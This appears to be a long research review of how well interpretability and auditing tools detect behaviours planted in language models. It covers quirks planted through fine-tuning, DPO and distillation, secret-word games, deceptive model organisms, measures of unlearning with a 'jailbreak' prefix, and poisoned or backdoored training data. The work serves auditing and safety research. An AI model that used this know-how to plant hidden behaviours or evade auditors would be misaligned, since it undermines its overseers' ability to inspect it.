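The researchers then work out what the shift means, using methods such as the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. They replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of d(j) and see which words the model now assigns high probability. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the most likely word was "Culinary".

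They can also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of d(j) to its activations while it answers an unrelated request. An automatic search picks the largest multiple that leaves the text coherent. One model had been fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers, yet had acquired a preference for cats. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

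Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give bad advice on subjects such as medicine, which also made them misbehave more widely. Another six played a game of giving hints about a secret word, and the last was the cat-loving model. At the most informative token position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the fine-tuning data.

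To check whether the traces were useful to someone who didn't know the answer, the researchers gave the traces to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also send a few prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning had been for. A second model graded the description from 1 to 5. The comparison agents saw ordinary replies to the 20 requests the researchers had used for steering, but no activation differences.

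| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent identified the broad aim more than twice as often with the activation differences as without them, and the details about 30 times as often. The second ratio is imprecise because its denominator is close to zero. A grade of 2 is also modest, since "cake baking" would earn it for the model with false facts about cakes. Still, an agent that had the differences and asked no questions did far better than one that asked 50 questions without them.

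The traces seem to come from the narrowness of the data, not from fine-tuning itself. Ordinary chat training, which turns a raw pretrained model into an assistant, left little or no detectable trace. Models adapted to a somewhat broader domain fell in between. In another test, Minder and colleagues used the raw pretrained model as the reference, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the planted false facts. The agent did about as well as before, because the traces of fine-tuning on documents about one subject outweighed those of the much broader training that came before it.

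### Overfitting, and a remedy that may not work

Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents slightly better by representing cakes all the time. Nothing in the training discourages this, because no document is about anything else.

They tested this explanation by removing the shift. At each position, they replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along d with the original activation's component. For example, in two dimensions with d pointing along the first, an original activation of (1, 2) and a fine-tuned one of (5, 3) would give (1, 3). If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting ordinary text. Both happened in the Qwen and Llama models they tested. The Gemma model got clearly worse on the fine-tuning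 data but did not improve on ordinary text. Minder and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that replacing any part of them did damage.

Based on this explanation, Minder and colleagues tried mixing in other data. They kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web pages. Adding one page for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. However, the Llama model also learned the false facts less well. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns what it is supposed to learn.

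### The model organism lottery

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same three harmless behaviours in many ways and measured how easily tools could find them. One set of models gives false advice about baking cakes, such as using a 450°F oven. Another favours Italian dishes when a user asks an open question about food, and the third brings up submarines in discussions of military subjects.

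The researchers trained each quirk into models in seven ways. Six were separate fine-tuning runs on a finished model, using conversations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the chosen response.

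The seventh method put the quirk into the model's normal training. OLMo 2 is an open model whose developers have published its training data, including about 378,000 preference pairs for a DPO stage late in training. Szablewski and colleagues altered or added less than 2.5% of the pairs, then ran the whole stage. For the Italian food quirk, they had a language model rewrite the chosen responses in about 1.2% of the pairs. For submarines, they adapted pairs from another data set, and for cakes, they generated new pairs in which the two responses differed in only one fact. The model therefore learned the quirk alongside everything else it learns at this stage, and nobody fine-tuned it afterwards.

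The researchers adjusted the length of training and the size of the updates until each method produced a given quirk at about the same strength, so that differences in strength would not decide the results. They measured strength on 435 prompts that should bring out the quirk. In the OLMo models they compared, the submarine quirk appeared in 75% to 81% of responses, the cake quirk in 23% to 31% and the Italian food quirk in 9% to 15%. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in at most 1% of responses.

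The first version of *The Model Organism Lottery*, from July 2026, covered 54 models and four tools: activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. The October revision covers 61 models and replaces sparse autoencoders with the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that researchers must first fit to the original model. On unrelated prompts, sparse autoencoders had found more than noise in only one of the twelve models where the researchers tried them.

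The logit lens results from the last layer show how much the planting method matters for the submarine quirk in OLMo. The lens is applied to the difference between the activations of the model with the quirk and those of the original model. The last column gives the average probability the lens assigns to words related to the quirk.

| How researchers planted the quirk | Responses with the quirk | Probability on related words |
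|---|---|---|
| In the normal DPO stage | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Separate DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Separate DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, quirk data only | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The behaviour is about equally strong in all five models, but the signal is 20 times as large in the last as in the first. Without the original model for comparison, the probability on related words was at most about 0.001% in every case. A developer may well have an earlier copy of its own model to subtract, but the difference would not show a behaviour that was already in that copy.

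Models that learned the quirk in the normal DPO stage were the hardest or second hardest to read with both activation oracles and steering, for essentially every quirk and base model. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these models 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models. The logit lens was an exception, as it read the Italian food quirk quite well in the model from the normal DPO stage.

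Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation. They collected replies from a model with a quirk and trained a different base model, the student, on them. When the quirk was about as strong, activation oracles identified it in only 16.3% of attempts on students of trained models, and in 5.6% when the teacher had learned the quirk through DPO. They suggest that quirk data often has an unnatural style that makes the planted quirk easier to detect, whereas a student is trained only on its teacher's ordinary writing. Distillation takes much less compute than rerunning a stage of normal training, so it may be the more practical way to make hard test cases.

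They disagree with Minder and colleagues about the effect of mixing. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk much harder to find in two cases, much easier in two, and made little difference in four. With the logit lens, mixing tended to make the quirk harder to find, as in the table.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups handled the strength of the planted behaviour. Minder and colleagues kept the number of planted documents fixed, so mixing in unrelated data could weaken the behaviour as well as its traces, as it did in Llama. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to restore the behaviour's strength. This can't be the whole explanation, because the traces also faded in Minder and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma models, where the false facts weakened less. The groups also used different tools and very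 different amounts of data. For now, researchers should not assume that mixing in unrelated data makes a test harder.

### Matrix effects in models

Chemists would call this a matrix effect, because the signal changed with the base model, the data source and the training method while the amount of the quirk stayed roughly constant. The change was also large by laboratory standards. The strongest and weakest signals in the table differed by a factor of 20, compared with about 3.5 for the strongest and weakest matrix effects on the cancer drug ETN101.

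The base model's effect was hard to predict. When Szablewski and colleagues repeated the work on Google's Gemma 3 1B, the planting methods ranked in much the same order for Italian food but in a substantially different order for cakes. They also trained a second set of submarine models on fully synthetic data instead of rewritten examples from existing data sets. These models showed the quirk about as often, but the tools generally had more trouble finding it. Shuffling the training data made little difference to the cake models, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the other results. But the cake quirk was already hard to detect, so this check is less informative than it would have been with submarines.

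Matching the strength rules out the explanation that tools did better on some models because those models showed the quirk more often. But models with the same strength can still behave differently. Suppose one model gives false advice whenever a user asks about oven temperature and never otherwise, while another gives it at random in 30% of conversations about cakes. If 30% of the test prompts ask about oven temperature, both models have a strength of 30%, although they have learned different things.

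Behaviours of similar strength can differ in how easy they are to find. Two submarine models trained on synthetic documents were about as strong as the others, but an investigator could often guess the quirk from their ordinary replies to unrelated requests, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison. Strength also describes only what a model does, not the internal changes that produce the behaviour, which white-box tools examine.

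Drug laboratories respond to matrix effects by testing a method in matrix from several sources. Szablewski and colleagues similarly recommend testing each tool on models whose behaviours were planted in many different ways, reporting the strength of each planted behaviour, and not relying on any single model's result. AuditBench varied the planting method, and its models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations, but it did not match the strength of the behaviours across methods.

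Their own evidence is limited because the models have about a billion parameters, the quirks are trivial, and the most realistic method changes only one late stage of training. They expect quirks from earlier stages to be harder to find but haven't tested this.

### Ground truth from natural behaviour

Researchers can avoid these problems by not planting anything. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues described a way to get known answers about behaviours that models already have. They look for something odd in a model's replies, change the prompt, and measure whether the oddity goes away.

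One example is a mistake by Gemma 3 27B. A user asked it to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 replies. When the inputs were called "a" and "b" instead, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. Nobody planted this error or knew its cause beforehand, but renaming the inputs showed that their names had a large effect.

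An AI agent carries out most of this work. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. It then runs about 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, at a total cost of around $2. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the explanation.

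Because the explanations may still be wrong, the researchers use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought those edits worth trying. After removing vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

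Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the conversation alone or with help from activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues scored it by how often it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one. None of the tools improved this score. Across all the settings they tried on Gemma, the change was between −0.012 and +0.004, and the margin of error always included zero. The result was the same for a second target model and for predictors from OpenAI and Google. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

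The tools influenced the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped. Their output usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, without connecting the two. For true claims, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly identified one as the cause of the other in only 0.6% of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues think the same tools do better on planted behaviours because these leave something unexpected in the model's activations. When a narrowly fine-tuned model hides a secret word, that word shows up in its activations even though nothing in the conversation has mentioned it, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In the randomNum case, nothing stood out because the cause was in the prompt all along.

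Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four natural behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with a natural language autoencoder. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. The cause found with the tool was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. These cases therefore don't show that the tool found anything that couldn't have been guessed from the description.

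Their main caveat is that the test is only a proxy. Predicting the model's answer to the edited prompt is not useful in itself, because anyone who can query the model can run the prompt and see the answer. People need interpretability tools for questions that no such experiment can settle. Poor results on the proxy suggest that a tool will also do poorly on those questions, but the proxy is informative only to the extent that both kinds of question depend on similar things inside the model.

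### Do results on plants still count?

The tools' failure on natural behaviours is hard to attribute to origin alone, because the studies also asked different questions. In the auditing games, the task was to find what a model was hiding, whereas Karvonen and colleagues asked whether a certain edit would change an answer. In Pando, the behaviours were planted and their causes were in the prompt, and sparse autoencoders and the logit lens failed there too. These tools may therefore have trouble with causes in the prompt, whether or not anyone planted the behaviour. Gradients helped in Pando, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test them.

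The evidence from activation differences is more direct, because the method that revealed so much about narrow fine-tuning found almost nothing after chat training. Success on a narrowly fine-tuned model should therefore count for little unless the tool also works on models with less obvious traces. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes a collection of models built to be deceptive, which its organiser considers too artificial for the results to carry over even to current leading models.

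A tool's failure to find a planted behaviour is evidence against the tool, and stronger evidence if planted behaviours are easier to find. White-box tools helped with only one group of AuditBench models. In Szablewski and colleagues' tests, most tools did poorly without the original model for comparison, even though the quirks came from ordinary fine-tuning. The same tools would probably not do much better on behaviours a model had picked up gradually from varied data.

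Some failures could still be specific to planted behaviours. The sparse autoencoders in Szablewski and colleagues' tests had been trained on the original Gemma model, before anyone planted a quirk in it. They might have a feature for submarines, but they could not have learned one for bringing up submarines unprompted. If the original model had picked up that habit during its own training, the autoencoders could have learned it too. It is reasonable to assume that planted behaviours are easier to find with tools that look for anything unusual, but researchers need to justify that assumption separately for tools that depend on what was common when the tools were trained.

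### Where the laboratory analogy is weakest

A planted behaviour may not be the same thing as a natural one, even when the outputs match. Two models can both mention submarines in 75% of military discussions through different internal processes, and nobody knows how to extract the behaviour from each model and check that the two are the same. Chemists who spike soil with DDT don't have this problem, because the added molecules are identical to those that have been in the soil for decades, though the older ones may be harder to extract.

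If a quirk is harder to read after normal DPO than after fine-tuning on conversations, the rest of the model may be obscuring the same quirk, which would be a matrix effect. Alternatively, the two methods may have created different quirks that produce similar behaviour, which would be a failure of representativeness. The current experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Planting a behaviour also changes the rest of the model, because fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for other things. When an auditor subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, the difference reflects the planted behaviour, the style of the training documents and any other side effects. A tool may therefore get credit for finding the behaviour when it has only detected the side effects.

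Behaviours also do not add up the way amounts do. The untreated OLMo model already mentioned submarines in about 21% of its responses to military prompts. Raising that rate to 75% does not add 54 units of the same habit, so the recovery formula has no exact counterpart for behaviours.

Synthetic RNA and cultured virus are closer parallels than DDT, because laboratories know they differ from the natural material and have to check whether the difference matters. The biological model organisms that gave these AI models their name have a similar weakness. Kaplan observes in *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience* that neuroscientists rarely choose species mainly for how well they represent others.

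To adapt the commutability test to AI models, researchers could measure the difference between two tools on planted behaviours and again on natural ones, then check whether the two differences agree. The existing results for natural language autoencoders do not agree, since the autoencoders helped auditors find a planted objective but added nothing on natural behaviours. However, those results come from different tasks. For a proper test, researchers would need to ask the same question about both kinds of behaviour, using experiments like Karvonen and colleagues' to establish the answers for the natural ones.

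## Can planted knowledge tell a good measure of forgetting from a bad one?

Planted knowledge is useful for exposing bad measures of forgetting, because researchers can apply each measure to models that learned certain facts and to models that never saw them. It is less useful for choosing the best measure, since the models of interest learned the facts and then went through unlearning, and nobody knows for certain what those models still contain.

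A measure can miss a fact that the model still stores, perhaps because unlearning trained the model to reply "I don't know". It can also give a high score for a fact the model never learned. This often happens with ROUGE, which in the version used here is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's reply in the same order. If the correct answer is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa" and the model replies "The author's full name is Chen Wei", five of the seven words match, so the reply scores 0.71 although the name is wrong.

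### TOFU

The planted facts for this work usually come from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to invent 200 writers and produce 20 questions and answers about each. In a trial version, most of the writers were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles were full of words such as "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". A model might guess facts like these without having learned them. The researchers therefore chose each writer's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

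They fine-tune a model on all 4,000 questions and then use an unlearning method to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The questions about these authors are the forget set, and the rest are the retain set. To get the retain model, they fine-tune the same starting model on the retain set alone. They also ask separate questions about real authors and world facts to check whether unlearning damaged anything else.

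To look beyond the model's replies, Maini and colleagues introduced the truth ratio. For each question, they compare five wrong answers with a paraphrase of the right one:

truth ratio = average p(wrong answer) / p(right answer, paraphrased),

where p is the probability the model gives an answer, adjusted for its length. They use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording. If p is 0.4 for the right answer and averages 0.1 for the wrong ones, the ratio is 0.25. A model that refuses to answer can still have a low ratio, which suggests that it has kept the fact.

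The benchmark's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether the truth ratios of the unlearned model and those of the retain model could come from the same distribution. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats a value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. But a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, which is more likely with the 40 questions about two authors than with the 400 questions about twenty authors.

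Facts can also be extracted from a model that scores well. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) attacked models whose forget quality was above 0.91 and extracted information they were meant to forget in 73% to 84% of responses, compared with 87.5% for a model without any unlearning.

### Thirty models with the facts and thirty without

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, used TOFU to test the measures themselves. They chose the version with 20 authors to forget and fine-tuned 60 copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. Thirty copies learned the facts about those authors and thirty did not.

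Each group used three sets of training data. The models with the facts learned them from the original questions, from paraphrased answers or from long biographies. The models without the facts trained on the retain set, either alone or with the forget-set questions and wrong answers, or with biographies of real celebrities. The last two sets make these models better controls, because a measure can't pass the test just by detecting exposure to similar questions or biographies. The researchers trained on each set at five learning rates, which control the size of the updates to the weights, and saved a copy after 5 and after 10 passes through the data, giving 30 models per group (3 × 5 × 2).

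They compared 12 measures, all scaled so that a higher score means more apparent knowledge:

- ROUGE, in three versions. One uses the original answer, one uses a paraphrased answer, and a "jailbreak" version starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:".
- The probability of the original answer, and of a paraphrase.
- A truth ratio rewritten as p(right) / [p(right) + p(wrong)].
- Exact memorisation, the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the earlier ones.
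- Extraction strength, which depends on how much of the answer the model needs to see before it completes the rest word for word. If it needs the first 3 of 10 tokens, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.
- Four membership-inference tests, called LOSS, ZLib, MinK and MinK++. They check whether the model's confidence distinguishes text in the forget set from similar text it has never seen.

Faithfulness is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them.

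ROUGE had a faithfulness of 0.79. There are 30 × 30 = 900 ways to pair a model that learned the facts with one that didn't. Assuming no ties, ROUGE scored the model that had learned the facts higher in about 711 pairs and lower in about 189. ROUGE is therefore informative about a group of models, but a single score is poor evidence of whether one model knows the facts.

### Relearning and quantisation

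No model in either group was trained to hide knowledge, so a measure could separate the groups perfectly and still wrongly score a model trained to say "I don't know" as having forgotten. Dorna and colleagues therefore also tested the measures on about 400 models, each put through one of eight unlearning methods. Nobody knew what knowledge these models still contained, so the researchers changed the models and checked whether each measure's original result still held.

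In the relearning test, they trained an unlearned model and a retain model on the forget set for one pass. If the facts are really gone, the unlearned model should learn them no faster than the retain model does. Let Δ be the rise in a measure's score. The robustness to relearning is

R = min[Δ(retain) / Δ(unlearned), 1].

Suppose the retain model's score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and the unlearned model's from 0.10 to 0.50. Then R is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, which suggests the unlearned model still had knowledge that the measure did not detect.

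The other test used quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, here with 4 bits each. It adds no information about the authors, so a jump in the score suggests that the knowledge was there all along. The robustness to quantisation is

Q = min[m(before) / m(after), 1],

where m is the unlearned model's score. A rise from 0.10 to 0.25 gives Q = 0.4. The labels in the paper's own formula invert this fraction, but its text makes clear that a rise should lower Q.

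These tests included only models that kept at least 80% of their general usefulness and that the measure being tested had classified as unlearned. Dorna and colleagues combined R and Q into a robustness score using the harmonic mean, 2RQ/(R + Q), which is low if either number is low. They then combined robustness with faithfulness in the same way. A measure needs to do well on both, because one that always gives the same score would be perfectly robust but useless.

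| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability, paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased answer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
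| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE, jailbreak | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference, MinK | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, MinK++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength did best overall. The truth ratio separated the two groups slightly better, but models that it classified as unlearned relearned the facts much faster than the retain model learned them. Three of the four membership-inference tests were also very faithful, but scored only about 0.5 under quantisation. Developers who use these tests to show that a model has forgotten private data could find the result reversed when they compress the model.

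Small differences in faithfulness are weak evidence that one measure is better than another. An AUC of 0.92 would have a standard error of about 0.04 even if all 60 models were independent, and the error is probably larger because the models share six sets of training data.

R can also be low because some unlearning methods overshoot, making the right answer less likely than it is in a model that never saw it. Suppose the unlearned model starts at 0.01, the retain model starts at 0.10, and both reach 0.30 after relearning. R is then 0.20/0.29, or about 0.69, although the two models end up at the same level. Part of the unlearned model's larger gain only brings it up to where the retain model started.

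Overshooting also affects which unlearning method looks best. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on a forgetting score built from four of the measures. GradDiff, which pushes the model away from the forget set while training it on the retain set, scored 0.97, compared with 0.31 for the retain model. It ranked first when they combined the forgetting score with general usefulness, but last when they added a privacy score based on similarity to the retain model.

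### Looking for the facts in the activations

All 12 measures use a model's outputs or the probabilities of its outputs. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) proposed a white-box measure, the Unlearning Depth Score. It needs the unlearned model, the retain model and the full model, which has learned everything and has not gone through unlearning.

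The researchers give all three models the same question and answer. One layer at a time, they replace the full model's activations with the retain model's at the positions where the model predicts the key words of the answer. They call a layer knowledge-encoding if this lowers the log-probability of those words by more than 0.05. They then repeat the replacement with activations from the unlearned model. If unlearning removed the fact, the log-probability should fall about as much as before. If the fact is still there, the full model can recover it from the unlearned model's activations, and the log-probability should hardly fall.

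Let D be the fall at a layer with the retain model's activations and U the fall with the unlearned model's. The score for one question is

depth = sum of D × clip(U/D) / sum of D,

where the sums run over the knowledge-encoding layers and clip limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the fact is as absent as it is from the retain model.

In one example, the answer was "historical fiction" and the unlearned model had learned to prefer "I don't know". At layer 13, D was 1.299 and U was 0.299, so only 23% of the knowledge had gone. The score over all layers was 0.21, while the logit lens gave 0.80 on the same scale. Lee, Kim and Jo explain that unlearning can shift activations so that the lens can no longer decode the fact, although the full model's later layers still can.

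They also checked the score at several levels, as chemists do with spikes of different sizes. They took models that had never seen 2, 10 or all 20 of the authors in the forget set. The 1-billion-parameter versions scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. The first two scores are close to the true shares of unseen authors, 10% and 50%. The last is 1 by construction because that model is the reference.

The new measure had a faithfulness of 0.971, the highest of 20 measures, on groups of models built to the same design as Dorna and colleagues'. Its combined robustness, based on 150 models from eight unlearning methods, was also the highest, at 0.932. The comparison with a retain model may help the measure, since ten of the thirty models without the facts were trained on the same data as that reference. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the measure CKA, which compares the overall geometry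 of the activations with the retain model's, reached only 0.648.

Lee, Kim and Jo changed the robustness formulas as well. Quantisation can damage a model's writing and so lower its ROUGE score for reasons unrelated to knowledge, but the original formula gives full marks for any fall. Their version penalises changes in both directions:

Q = 1 − |m(after) − m(before)| / [m(after) + m(before)]
R = 1 − |Δ(unlearned) − Δ(retain)| / [|Δ(unlearned)| + |Δ(retain)|].

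Some of the earlier results now look quite different. The truth ratio's robustness to relearning fell from 0.43 to 0.23. The membership-inference tests scored between 0.88 and 0.94 under quantisation, whereas LOSS and MinK had earlier scored 0.48. The new formula is more lenient about rises, but that alone can't explain the improvement, because if 0.48 was an average over models, the formula could give at most about 0.65 for the same scores. The choice of models probably matters more. Dorna and colleagues used only models unlearned at a low learning rate for this test, because quantisation undoes unlearning most easily in those. Lee, Kim and Jo describe no such restriction. Membership inference may therefore be weak under quantisation only for models that unlearning changed slightly.

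The depth score's main practical drawback is that it needs a retain model, which developers rarely have outside a benchmark. A version that uses only the falls caused by the unlearned model's activations ranks the 150 models almost identically (rank correlation 0.994), but it has no fixed value that means "forgotten".

### Models that also process images

In *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, Chen, He and colleagues (October 2026) extended the test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. They used MLLMU-Bench, a privacy benchmark that plants facts through fine-tuning, and again trained models on three datasets with the facts and three without.

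The ranking of the 13 measures was very different. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, did best overall at 0.950, and ROUGE came second, although it had been eighth of 12 in the text-only test. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov comparison with the retain model had the highest faithfulness, at 0.991. The truth ratio scored 0.814 for faithfulness and 0.992 for robustness to relearning. MinK++ came last overall, at 0.493.

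Some of the difference comes from the formula for quantisation. Chen and colleagues apply the ratio to the amount forgotten instead of the amount known. If a model's apparent knowledge doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, Dorna and colleagues' formula gives 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, while Chen and colleagues' gives 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. High quantisation scores are therefore much easier to get in this benchmark.

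The planted knowledge may also have been weak, which could help explain why fill-in-the-blank questions had a faithfulness of only 0.626. In the same paper's comparison of unlearning methods, the model trained on all the facts filled in 13.5% of the blanks about the forget set correctly, and the retain model 12.5%. The fully trained model had learned something, because it gave the right answers a higher average probability (0.50 compared with 0.25). But that knowledge had little effect on how it filled in the blanks, so a measure based on them could detect little of it.

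### How far the rankings apply

The text-only results come from one small model and 20 invented authors. The multimodal test changed the model, the data and one of the formulas together, so it shows that the ranking can change but not which difference caused it. Even repeating the same design changed some figures. Dorna and colleagues found a faithfulness of 0.90 for exact memorisation, and Lee, Kim and Jo found 0.82.

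TOFU's facts may not be completely new to a model either. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) warns that information leaking through GPT-4's writing may make the retain model an imperfect standard. Facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may also be stored differently from those learned in pretraining, so a measure that detects one kind may miss the other.

A measure can also be fitted too closely to the test. Dorna and colleagues have released more than 450 models, including both groups of 30, so anyone can adjust a new measure until it separates the two groups. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest a depth score of 0.77 as the cut-off for calling a model "erased", which is the value that best divided the two groups of 1-billion-parameter models. In 8-billion-parameter models, the score for a model never trained on half of the authors was 0.46 instead of 0.50, so this cut-off may be too strict for larger models. A fairer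 test would fix the measure and its cut-off first, then apply them to unseen models with different facts, planted in different ways.

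## Do unlearning methods remove poisons and backdoors planted in the training data?

Unlearning methods often fail to remove the effects of poisoned training data, although many can remove a simple backdoor. Poisoned data are training examples that someone has altered to change how a model behaves. Tests of whether a model has forgotten facts mostly check if it can still produce certain answers, but a poison changes how the model treats new inputs. If unlearning gives the same result as retraining without the poisoned examples, that change should disappear.

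### Checking a deletion request

People who ask a company to delete their data from a model usually can't tell whether it has done so. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020) suggest that users mark their data with a private backdoor before handing it over. For images, each user picks four pixels and a target label at random, sets those pixels to a fixed value in half of their images, and gives these images the target label. A model trained on them learns to assign that label to images with the mark. After asking for deletion, the user sends the model new marked images and counts how many receive the target label.

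Let q be the probability of a hit if the company deleted the data, and p the probability if it did not. The user accuses the company if there are at least c hits. The test can go wrong in two ways:

α = probability of c or more hits when the hit rate is q
β = probability of fewer than c hits when the hit rate is p.

A type I error means wrongly accusing an honest company, and a type II error means failing to catch a dishonest one. The probabilities of both errors can be calculated from the binomial formula, which gives the probability of exactly k hits in n trials at a hit rate of r as C(n,k) rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

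Suppose q is 0.1, p is 0.8 and the user sends five images. If an accusation requires three hits, α is about 0.9% and β about 5.8%. Requiring four hits lowers α to 0.05% but raises β to 26%. More queries reduce both errors. With ten images and a threshold of five hits, α is about 0.2% and β about 0.6%. The user can estimate p by querying the model before asking for deletion, and q by testing a mark the model has never seen.

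Sommer and colleagues tested this on four image data sets and one of news articles. In each test, 5% of users marked half their data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the hit rate was 95.7% for users whose data the model trained on and 7.8% for users whose data it did not. With 30 queries and α set at 0.1%, β was about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Marking the data lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by half a percentage point. The test is weaker when the provider adapts to it.

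These figures use average hit rates, and the test can be less reliable for individual users. A few users would have accused an honest company because they got many hits from a model that had never seen their data. Someone else had probably chosen a similar mark and the same label. Sommer and colleagues therefore recommend that users pool their results. On CIFAR-10, the test had a 3.8% chance of failing to keep β below 0.1% for a single user, and a less than 0.001% chance for a group of three.

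Sommer and colleagues designed the test to distinguish a company that deleted the data from one that ignored the request. They suggest companies could also use it to evaluate approximate unlearning, but a method that only partly works is harder to detect. Suppose q is 0.1 and unlearning lowers the hit rate from 95% to 30%. With 30 queries, the user must set the threshold to at least 10 hits to keep α below 0.1%, and at 10 the model would pass about 59% of the time. With 100 queries and a threshold of 21 hits, it would pass less than 2% of the time.

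Even a reliable test that uses only one kind of mark may miss other effects of the data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a model can pass one check of unlearning and fail another.

### Eight methods, all given the full set of poisons

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on several kinds of poison. They made the task as easy as they reasonably could by giving each method every poisoned example as its forget set. The models were a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. In the main tests they poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data and allowed each method up to 10% of the compute used for the original training.

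The methods work as follows:

- Gradient descent continues training on the retain set. Noisy gradient descent does the same but adds random noise to the updates.
- CFk continues training only the last few layers on the retain set, while EUk resets those layers and trains them again.
- Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the forget set. NegGrad+ combines this with ordinary training on the retain set.
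- SCRUB trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set.
- Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) weakens the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the other data.

A method succeeded if it matched a model retrained without the poisons, both in accuracy and in how much the poisons still affected it, but no method did this across the tests.

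The first kind of poison, called indiscriminate, lowers accuracy on all images. The table shows the percentage of test images the model classified correctly after ten passes through the data.

| Model | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Gradient descent | 87.7 | 86.7 |
| SCRUB | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| CFk | 71.2 | 63.8 |
| EUk | 49.9 | 43.3 |
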